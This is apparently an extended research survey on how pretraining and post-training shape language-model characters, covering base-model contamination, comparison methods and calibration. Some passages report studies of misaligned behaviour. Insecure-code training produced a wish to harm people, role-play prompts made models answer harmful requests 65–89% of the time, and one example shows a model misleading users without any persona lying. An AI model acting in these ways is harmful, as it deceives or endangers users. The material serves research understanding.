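The character view began as an account of base models. Andreas (2022) notes in *Language Models as Agent Models* that training text comes from many people who contradict each other. But each document usually has one author, so a model can better predict the rest of a document by inferring what its author believes and wants.

Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed a set of propositions A, the second believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The articles were not labelled by author. Of the articles the model then generated, 31% were consistent with the first type, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type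 from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced propositions from A 89% of the time.

Andreas concluded that the model as a whole is not an agent, since it holds no consistent view of its small world, but that it can act like any one of the authors it was trained on. Real text is much messier, and he acknowledges that real models infer their authors less reliably. Even so, if a base model affirms a disputed proposition in one document and denies it in the next, there may be no fact about what "the model" believes, only facts about what it writes as each kind of author.

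The pseudonymous writer janus gave this idea its best-known vocabulary the same year, in the essay *Simulators*. On this account, a model such as GPT is a simulator and the characters it produces are simulacra. The simulator need not have goals that persist across texts, even when a simulacrum pursues its own goals consistently.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, took up these terms and added that a model, unlike an actor, does not settle on one character in advance. They compared it to a chatbot playing twenty questions that claims to have thought of an object. If the player asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The chatbot had not chosen an object, and its answers had only narrowed the set of possible ones. Likewise, a conversation narrows the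 set of characters that the model might be writing without necessarily reducing it to one.

Users have coaxed chatbots into threats and abuse, which shows that the base model can produce such characters. But on this view the base model has no true self for these conversations to expose, and Shanahan and colleagues describe the result as "role-play all the way down". They state that their focus is the base model before any reinforcement learning. The coin-flip test concerns a post-trained model, so it does not contradict their account, but it makes the account harder to extend to finished assistants.

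An assistant is also an odd character to ask a model to write, since early developers had no existing example to point to. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the character was badly underspecified, and that models filled the gap partly with whatever people had written about language models. If so, some of an assistant's traits come from descriptions of earlier chatbots rather than from raters or ordinary human characters. The experiment by Tice and colleagues shows that such descriptions can have a strong effect, since synthetic documents about AI changed how often models chose misaligned actions.

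Marks and colleagues combine these ideas in their persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. On this view, to predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of person would give that response to that prompt, and expects the Assistant to become more like that person.

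The method accounts for some surprising results. Models trained to insert security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people. This wider effect disappeared when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because someone who writes insecure code on request need not be malicious. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. Models also show stray human traits. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It is hard to see what in post-training would have rewarded that, but people in ordinary text often make such offers.

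One objection to these explanations is that they came after the results. If training on insecure code had caused no wider harm, a defender of the persona selection model might have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well. The objection has some force, though the training examples introduced flaws that nobody had requested, which is less typical of carelessness. The opposite result would have been harder to explain for the bird names, since few people today use nineteenth-century names. Predictions published in advance by the model's supporters would still be stronger evidence for it.

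The theory also needs a clearer account of failure. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the language model was combining contradictory information about the Assistant and failing to produce a believable character. They may be right, but if every response unlike a human's counts as a failed attempt at a human-like one, little evidence could count against the theory.

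### Which character is speaking

The character view makes attribution harder in practice, because an investigator must establish which character produced the behaviour. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name. It answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered its activations away from the Assistant end of the axis, leaving the weights unchanged, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

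Ordinary conversation can produce a milder version of this effect. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. Activations stayed in the Assistant's usual range when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, but not how far that position had moved since the previous response. The team infers that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

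Deliberate role-play prompts changed behaviour much more. Prompts that assigned a character likely to comply with harmful requests produced harmful responses between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a character. In Qwen and Llama, preventing activations from falling below their typical value on the axis removed nearly 60% of the harmful responses without lowering performance on the benchmarks used.

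A test of short technical questions therefore measures the Assistant, and its results may not hold for the character that answers a distressed user after fifteen messages. But blaming every harmful response on some other character would be circular, because it would make the Assistant harmless by definition. The axis provides a partial check, because it measures the character separately from the harm. Position on the axis in one turn correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful responses in the next. Angels and demons lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

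### From shoggoth to operating system

Marks and colleagues ask whether the product could still surprise someone who knew everything about the Assistant's character. They set out a range of views that differ in how much goal-directed behaviour they attribute to something other than the character.

At one extreme, the language model is seen as a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction usually drawn with a friendly mask. It has alien goals of its own, plays the Assistant only as a means to them, and might stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation. At the other extreme, the language model is seen as an operating system or a simulation engine, and all the goals belong to the characters it runs. On this view, post-training may make small changes to the engine, such as adding a filter that blocks sexual content, but these changes don't amount to new goals.

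The "router" view lies between them, holding that post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to write. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although no character in it had that aim.

In another example from Marks and colleagues, a base model can write the characters Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer then trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write an Alice who lies. It might instead learn to write Alice for most questions and Bob for questions about the Olympics, which would mislead the user without any character lying. Both versions could give the same answers, so someone who reads only the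 outputs could not tell whether dishonesty had become part of the Assistant's character.

On another view, the language model writes a whole story, and the Assistant is one part of it. The story might take a bad turn that the Assistant never intended, as when a decent character in a novel is slowly corrupted.

Each of these views can accommodate the coin-flip result:

| View | Source of goal-directed behaviour | Explanation of the coin flip |
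|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The language model itself | The model has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's and acts on them in any text. |
| Router | The characters, plus a mechanism that selects among them | A mechanism that learned to steer away from harmful tasks also operates in the user's turn. |
| Story | The plot, or an implied author | The model has learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. |
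| Operating system | The characters alone | The Assistant's traits leak into other text, including the user's words. |

The explanation in the router row is an extrapolation, because Marks and colleagues explain the other three rows but not that one. They regard the test as evidence against a stricter position, which holds that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text and that training has only changed its estimate of who is speaking. They do not think the test does much to distinguish between the other positions.

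A variation on the test might be more informative. If the coin decided which task a human colleague had to carry out, a preference about the Assistant's own work should have no effect, but a general tendency to avoid harmful subjects should still favour the harmless result. There is some evidence for such a tendency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given a plain document that began as instructions for making anthrax, although nothing in the text marked it as a conversation with an assistant.

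The choice among these views makes little difference to deciding which training stage caused the behaviour. The base model showed no consistent preference and the post-trained model showed a strong one, so something in post-training produced it. The choice matters more for prediction. The operating system view implies that the Assistant's character should be a good guide to its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, while the shoggoth view implies that those are the situations where the character should fail as a guide.

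### Whether the character account will last

Marks and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the Assistant explains most of what current products do. First, post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, though researchers have not settled this. Second, reusing a character is an easy way for a model to fit its training, because nearly all post-training consists of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly give the desired response. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates instead of growing new limbs.

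Both reasons could weaken as post-training grows. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from random weights, without using human games. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore arise without any character to imitate, and longer post-training gives it more opportunity to do so. Marks and colleagues also imagine jobs that no human character has done, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once. However, developers use text from each generation of assistants to pretrain the next, so later models have a more detailed AI character to draw on.

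Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, although developers expanded post-training substantially that year. They present this as an impression and consider it plausible either that the model will stay useful or that it will become much less so. nostalgebraist, who helped develop the idea, has since become more doubtful, judging by the title "LLM Assistant Personas Seem Increasingly Incoherent (Some Subjective Observations)" (2026), listed in gwern.net's *'AI mode collapse' directory*.

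The Assistant could also remain a single character but change until it resembled nobody in the pretraining text. The character view would still be true in a sense, but knowledge of human and fictional characters would no longer help predict what the Assistant does.

### When to explain a behaviour by the base model

An informal proposal known as the "base model lens" is to seriously consider habits from pretraining as an explanation when a post-trained model does something strange. For example, in a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and a surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given the same answer to altered versions in which it is wrong, sometimes even after noticing the change. On this view, they do so because the original riddle appears so often in pretraining text that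 its usual ending is very probable, not because they are unable to reason about families.

The same idea can lead to better prompts. Assistants asked for a random number between 1 and 10 heavily favour some numbers. Pretraining text probably includes long tables of random digits, so a base model should have learned to continue them with each digit about equally likely. Asking for a hundred digits and starting the assistant's response with the first ten is supposed to bring out that ability.

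The proposal recommends trying more usual explanations before turning to the base model. This is sensible, because it's easy to invent a pretraining origin for almost any behaviour. For example, assistants tend to match the user's tone. This could come from pretraining, since documents usually keep the same style throughout, or from post-training, if raters liked responses in their own style. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing the assistant with its base model. If the base model matches tone just as strongly in similar dialogues, pretraining is enough to explain the habit, but if it does so much less, post-training has probably strengthened it.

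The coin-flip test shows how the lens can mislead. When predicting a user's next word, the base model gave heads and tails about equal chances, but the post-trained model did not. Someone relying on the lens would have expected the two models to match, because this task looks like simple text prediction. Marks and colleagues found the difference because they could run both models. Outside researchers cannot repeat the base model's half of the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

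## Finding a real base model and testing it fairly

Anyone can download the base version of an open model such as Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2 and compare it with the assistant built from it. But the comparison isolates the effect of post-training only if the base model hasn't already learned from data similar to that used in post-training and the test puts neither model at a disadvantage.

### What the word "base" can hide

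Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a well-documented example. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the developers added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to Qwen 2's pretraining text to make the model better at following instructions, as they had for earlier Qwen models. They also used existing Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it.

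For Qwen 2.5, the team expanded the pretraining text from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), two post-trained models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical counterpart, wrote synthetic text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, which the team filtered with reward models. Preferences about how an assistant should answer may therefore have shaped the base model before post-training began. For Qwen 3, the team doubled the number of tokens and used Qwen 2.5 to clean up text extracted from PDF-like documents, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

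Like Olmo 3 Base, these still count as base models, but they are poor evidence of what a model learns from human writing alone. If Qwen 2.5's base model and its assistant share a habit, the base model may have learned it from text written by an older assistant. If the assistant shows more of the habit, the difference may reflect only the last part of the effect of assistant-like text.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes an experiment that required models with no earlier fine-tuning, to avoid confounding effects, so it used base checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Neither had been post-trained, but Qwen 2.5 had already learned from text written by post-trained models.

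Other developers also make the distinction between base and post-trained models less clear. NVIDIA distributes the dataset Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, which *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes as SFT-style data meant for blending into pretraining. The dataset's code portion made up 12% of the training text for the dQwen3.5 models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that Yandex built its Alice AI LLM 235B Base by continuing to train one of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Some of the Yandex model's behaviour may therefore come from Alibaba's training.

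A base model may even have been trained on the test questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose last phase of pretraining included paraphrased benchmark questions. The developers meant to use only the benchmarks' training questions, but their software chose files by name and included the evaluation questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, because those files were labelled "train". The developers later removed material from four affected benchmarks and published a corrected dataset.

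Even an accurate description of the intended training mix can mislead, because the actual mix may differ. The developers of VectraYX-600M, a small model described in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), set instruction data at 10% of the mix and code and technical text at 23%. The instruction dataset was so small that it ran out early, and its actual share was about 0.1%. Code and technical text ended up at about 65%.

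### The dispute over refusal

Base models can also learn an assistant's phrases without the developer deciding to teach them, because people have posted chatbot conversations online since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This possibility mattered in a dispute over refusal.

In an informal experiment, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Removing an internal refusal direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. The researchers concluded that models learn to refuse during pretraining, and that post-training often strengthens this existing mechanism.

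Commenters asked whether these were pure base models. They pointed to the instruction data in Qwen 2 and suspected that Qwen 1.5 had seen similar data. The Qwen team's remark about its earlier models is consistent with that suspicion. Commenters also noted that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If filtering removes many examples of people complying with harmful requests, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining text.

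LLaMA 1 is the best evidence that chatbot text in the pretraining data doesn't explain all the refusals. Its pretraining text predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half the requests. Unlike the others, its refusals were short and blunt, and they often included claims not to understand the request or know how to help. The experiment counted phrases, so it could not distinguish these claims from objections to the request. Removing the refusal direction did not work on LLaMA 1 either. Chatbot text therefore isn't necessary for a base model to refuse, but it may explain why newer base models refuse so much like assistants.

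A base model's refusal rate partly reflects which character the prompt suggests. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though many of these refusals again gave incompetence as the reason. One commenter noted that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to have fewer scruples than an "assistant".

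### Three tiers of exposure to instructions

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) ran an experiment mainly about exposure to instructions. The experiment examined explanation by analogy in seven pairs of base and post-trained models from three families.

Xu took 1,000 concepts from questions on Reddit forums and wrote prompts that asked for either a technical explanation or an analogy. Xu computed an analogy direction for each model from the average activations for each kind of prompt, as Du and colleagues did for truthfulness. Xu then added this direction to the model's activations while it answered a technical prompt. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rated each response from 1 to 5 on the quality of its analogy, its fluency and whether it addressed the question. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

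The method worked on post-trained models. For Gemma 2 9B, steering raised the average score on 300 new concepts from 3.22 to 3.94, while random directions of the same length had no effect. Asking for an analogy worked better, with a score of 4.54.

The table shows the scores under steering for each pair of models, measured on a separate set of 100 prompts at each model's best layer. The last column gives the highest cosine similarity, across all pairs of layers, between the analogy directions in the base and post-trained models. A value of 1 means the directions point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

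| Model | Base score | Post-trained score | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 |

Xu sorts the models into three tiers: "true base models" (Gemma 2), in which the direction exists but steering does nothing useful; "pre-wired base models" (Qwen 2.5), in which steering partly works; and fully instruction-tuned models. Llama 3.1's base model falls on the boundary between the first two. On this account, the total amount of instruction data in a model's training is what matters, and the label "base" is a poor guide to that amount.

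The scores show that base models differ greatly, but they are weak evidence about analogies. Gemma's base models scored about 1.2 for addressing the question, whatever Xu did. With that score, even perfect marks for analogy and fluency would give a harmonic mean of only 2.43, so steering could not have made these models look successful. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 14B scored 2.98 on the test prompts without steering, so its base model's 3.05 could come mostly from answering questions fluently. Xu acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate a failure of steering from a general inability to follow instructions.

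The other measurements are inconclusive. Llama's similarity is lower than any of Gemma's, although Llama is supposed to lie between Gemma and Qwen. When Xu compared both models in a pair at the same layer, Qwen's similarities fell to between 0.17 and 0.46, no higher than Gemma's 0.31 to 0.55. Xu also used KL divergence to measure how far steering shifted each model's output probabilities. A small shift can't establish whether the direction was already connected to the output, because Xu took it as evidence of a disconnection in Gemma's base models but of an existing connection in the post-trained Qwen 2.5 32B.

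The tiers are based on the developers' descriptions of their training data, which don't fully match Xu's account. Xu states that Qwen 2.5's pretraining ended with data of SFT quality. The pretraining section of the Qwen 2.5 report describes text written by post-trained models, but no such final stage. Xu also calls Gemma 2 a pure next-token predictor. But according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 followed a recipe similar to Gemma 2's, including knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. If the teacher had learned from instructions, some of its behaviour could have passed to the student.

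With only three families, the effect of exposure to instructions also can't be separated from the effects of other differences between Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models. A stronger experiment would train one model several times with different amounts of instruction data and keep everything else the same.

### Checkpoints from before the instructions

A few developers release earlier checkpoints for this kind of research. The American company Arcee AI published three versions of a model with about 400 billion parameters, described in *Trinity Large*. TrueBase was taken after 10 trillion tokens of training, Base at the end of pretraining at 17 trillion, and Preview after light post-training. Arcee says it released TrueBase because most "base" models have some instruction data "baked in". TrueBase's model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists its instruction data as "None".

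The three checkpoints can narrow down when a behaviour appeared, but a difference between TrueBase and Preview reflects more than post-training. Between TrueBase and Base, the model trained on another 7 trillion tokens with a growing share of mathematics and code. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, the developers also lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and increased the length of text the model could handle. An investigator should therefore compare Preview with Base to study post-training, and use TrueBase to check whether a behaviour was present before this additional training.

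TrueBase's training data also contains model-written text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix that included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of these came from models rewriting web pages, sometimes as questions and answers. TrueBase's training data therefore probably included many questions followed by model-written answers, even if nobody labelled them as instructions.

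Its size also makes it expensive to run. A smaller option is Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, a 26-billion-parameter checkpoint taken before the final phase of pretraining. Olmo 3's pretraining checkpoints and the Pythia models are also candidates, with the advantage of public training data.

For some models, no base checkpoint can exist. *It's All Training* (2026) presents models that were trained from scratch in one stage on synthetic text and follow instructions without separate SFT or RLHF. Their earlier checkpoints would only have seen less of the same mixture. To find out where a behaviour in these models came from, an investigator would have to change the data and train again.

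### How the test can create a difference

Once investigators have a suitable base model, they must decide how to prompt it. Researchers disagree about sycophancy in base models, for example, and how they prompt a model can affect the answer.

The simplest approach is to give both models identical input. This controls the wording, but it can put one model at a disadvantage. In the refusal experiment, Qwen's base model handled the chat template, while Gemma's mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until the researchers changed the format. Giving each model the format that suits it avoids this problem, but then the models differ in format as well as training. Where possible, it is best to run both models in both formats, which shows the effect of the format.

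Examples in the prompt can help a base model recognise the task. The Qwen team gave its Qwen 2 base models five worked examples for GSM8K and for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The examples show the model how to format an answer so that an automatic grader can read it. But examples also demonstrate behaviour. If the sample conversations show an assistant politely correcting its users, the model will probably flatter the next user less. A test of how often a behaviour occurs therefore needs examples that neither encourage nor discourage it, or no examples at all.

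Another choice is whether to measure probabilities or generated text. Suppose a model gives the word "garage" a probability of 0.02 and "fridge" a probability of 0.01. A test that compares only these two words counts this as a choice of "garage", although the model would write something else 97% of the time. Generated text avoids this problem, but someone has to interpret it, and a rambling base model can fail for reasons unrelated to the question. The choice doesn't always matter. On MMLU, TrueBase scored 78.5% by either method. On the hardest GPQA questions, it scored 40.9% when the test compared the probabilities of the options and 37.9% when the model wrote its answer, a gap smaller than the standard error of either score.

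For generated text, the result also depends on temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens more or less dominant. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

Suppose the first token determines whether a response refuses or complies, and the probability of refusal is 0.3 in a base model and 0.6 in the assistant trained from it. At temperature 1, the models refuse 30% and 60% of the time. At 0.5, the rates become about 16% and 69%, and with greedy decoding they become 0% and 100%. The refusal experiment used greedy decoding, so its rates of 48% and 90% are the shares of prompts refused under that procedure, not the probability that a user would see a refusal at a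 normal temperature.

Detecting rare behaviours takes many samples. If a model does something 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent samples will miss it, and 300 samples reduce that chance to about 5%. More samples of the same prompt don't make up for a narrow set of prompts, because the behaviour may be common on prompts that nobody tried.

### One prompt for 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, show how much the choice of format can matter. They tested whether language models keep track of what a character believes. In one story, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and they compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. In other versions, David is present when the wine moves, so the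 correct answer is "fridge". They used 12 stories with 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages.

All 41 models, 21 of them post-trained, received the same plain passages to complete. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The best models reached 74.5% and people about 82.7%. The post-trained models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the 20 base models. This gap of roughly 6 points doesn't measure the effect of post-training, because the sample included the Pythia family, which has only base models. When the team controlled for model size and the amount of training text, post-training made no significant difference to accuracy.

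Having to complete a passage might put assistants at a disadvantage, so Trott and colleagues retested the 21 post-trained models. They put each story in the model's own chat template, asked where David thinks the wine is, and supplied the opening of the answer. Average accuracy rose to 62%. The best models did not improve, and none matched people, so the study's main conclusion held. But the change of format would have widened the raw gap between base and post-trained models from about 6 points to about 9, and a reader could easily have mistaken the extra 3 points for something the models learned about belief in post-training.

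The retest changed the template and the wording together, so it doesn't show which one helped. It still compared the probabilities of two words after a prepared opening, and didn't test how well the assistants would do if they wrote their own answers.

### Opposite results from two similar tasks

The choice of task can even reverse the result. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether Qwen 3 models work out a later word before writing an earlier one that must agree with it. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only if the model is going to write "accountant". In another task, four of five dogs leave, and the model must continue "Now there" with "is" rather than "are".

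Hanna and Ameisen measured recall, which is how often a model chose a given word when that word was required. They reported it separately for each word, because a model that always writes "a" gets every "a" case right and every "an" case wrong. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base models had slightly higher recall of "an" than the post-trained ones. On the dogs task, the post-trained models did much better, and only they eventually reached high recall of "is". Two investigators who each ran a different one of these tasks would have drawn opposite conclusions about post-training.

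Hanna and Ameisen suggest that choosing between "a" and "an" resembles ordinary pretraining text, while the dogs task involves mathematics, which post-training emphasises. This can't be the whole explanation, because the base models wrote the correct number even when given the wrong verb. They could do the arithmetic but failed to use the number when choosing the verb.

The prompts also differed, since the original dogs task included an instruction to repeat and complete the sentence, which the base models did not receive. Hanna and Ameisen found that removing the instruction had little effect, so the prompt is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

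### What to record about the baseline

A comparison between a base model and an assistant should come with these details, marked "unknown" where the developer has not disclosed them:

- the exact checkpoint, and any earlier model from which its training began
- the instruction data, model-written text and benchmark questions in its training text, in the amounts actually used
- the date of the newest web text, and any filtering or distillation
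- everything that separates the two checkpoints besides post-training, such as additional pretraining
- the full prompt given to each model, including the template, any description of the assistant and any examples
- whether the test measured probabilities or generated text, and how it scored them
- the temperature, the number of different prompts and the number of samples per prompt

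## What the pretraining objective implies: calibration and false statements

Researchers have argued that the prediction loss should make base models both calibrated and prone to hallucination. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, and hallucinations are false statements that sound plausible. The argument about hallucination assumes that the model is well calibrated.

### Why prediction loss favours calibration

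Suppose that on a large group of questions a base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70%, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a simple adjustment would lower the model's loss. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it could reduce this to 60% and raise the probabilities of the other answers in proportion. The correct answer would then lose some probability on 60% of the questions and gain some on the other 40%. The average change in loss would be

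0.6 × ln(0.7 / 0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should already have made the adjustment. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a model that is too cautious.

For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence in an option is the probability it assigns to that option's letter. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore draw 50 responses at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. They treat the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the responses as the model's semantic confidence.

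Suppose 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin. The model's answer is Paris, with a confidence of 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its answers are right 70% of the time across all the questions on which its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment like the one above would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible, but so far researchers have proved only weaker versions of it.

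Whether an adjustment is easy depends on what the model can compute before it starts generating an answer. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change the probability of its first token, which might be "It's" or "The". It therefore needs an estimate of how its answers will be distributed, but it doesn't have to identify the correct one.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no such prediction for step-by-step reasoning, because a model often can't predict which answer its reasoning will produce. It also doesn't guarantee calibration after training on rewards, because the proof concerns prediction loss.

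### What the measurements show

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples in the desired answer style, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) reasoning followed by an answer.

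Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This is possible because a weak model can be calibrated by spreading its answers widely when it is likely to be wrong.

The table shows calibration error on OpenMathInstruct-2 for two models. The error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.02 means a gap of about two percentage points.

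| Response style | Qwen 3 8B, base | Qwen 3 8B, post-trained | Mixtral 8x7B, base | Mixtral 8x7B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 | 0.019 | 0.527 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.043 | 0.209 |
| Step by step | 0.203 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.090 |

The 0.947 figure may reflect trouble with the format as well as overconfidence. An overconfident model's error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so about 95% of the scored answers must have been wrong. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for a single word, and the team excluded those responses.

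The last row is an exception to the common claim that post-training damages calibration. When Qwen 3 8B reasoned step by step, its post-trained version was better calibrated than its base version. The base models were underconfident when they reasoned this way. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at a GSM8K problem reached the same answer, the model's confidence was only 60%, but the most common answer was almost always right.

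To test the proposed mechanism, the team trained small add-ons to five Qwen 2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, what answers each model would give. Models were well calibrated where their add-ons predicted successfully. Prediction and calibration were both poor for step-by-step reasoning, and for full-sentence answers from the smallest model. The add-ons never learned which answers were correct, so this is good evidence that calibration depends on a model's ability to anticipate its own answers.

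The theory also applies only when the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If people often repeat a false belief in writing, a model can predict their text well and still be confidently wrong.

### The loss matters more than the stage

In theory, calibration can survive SFT because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with an SFT version and a version trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the SFT version and the base model were better calibrated.

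A simple example shows how rewards can cause this. Suppose a model can't distinguish between questions of a certain kind, where answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, giving A and B in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always answering A earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model's confidence in A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this shift but doesn't prevent it. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best solution under RLHF gives A a final probability of about 92%.

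The problem comes from rewarding correctness alone, which, as Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, does not penalise a model for being confident and wrong. They describe recent work that trains models to give a confidence score with each answer. Reinforcement learning with a different reward might therefore preserve calibration or even improve it.

SFT may also harm calibration, even though it uses the same prediction loss as pretraining. A model can fit a narrow set of example responses well and be poorly calibrated on other questions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a related ability, producing answers in specified proportions. An instruction-tuned Mistral 7B did worse than its base model, and public descriptions of its training mention SFT but not RLHF. This shows that training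 with the same loss can distort a base model's probabilities, although the test did not measure calibration.

The best-known early evidence that post-training affects calibration comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). On a multiple-choice test, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) reprints the plots.

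Studies like this tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so they could not show whether that format was partly responsible. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of post-training and the chat format in six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave each base model multiple-choice questions from MMLU as plain text, then gave the post-trained version the same questions both as plain text and in its chat template.

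Average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models with plain text, and 0.22 with the template. Post-training therefore accounted for most of the increase. The increase varied greatly between models. The base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B both had an error of about 0.06, but after post-training, the error with the template was 0.11 for Llama and 0.42 for Gemma.

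The template matters more when a model judges an answer already in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and measured the post-trained model's confidence in it. Depending on the method, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Some of the overconfidence therefore depends on who appears to be speaking, as one would expect if post-training shapes a character.

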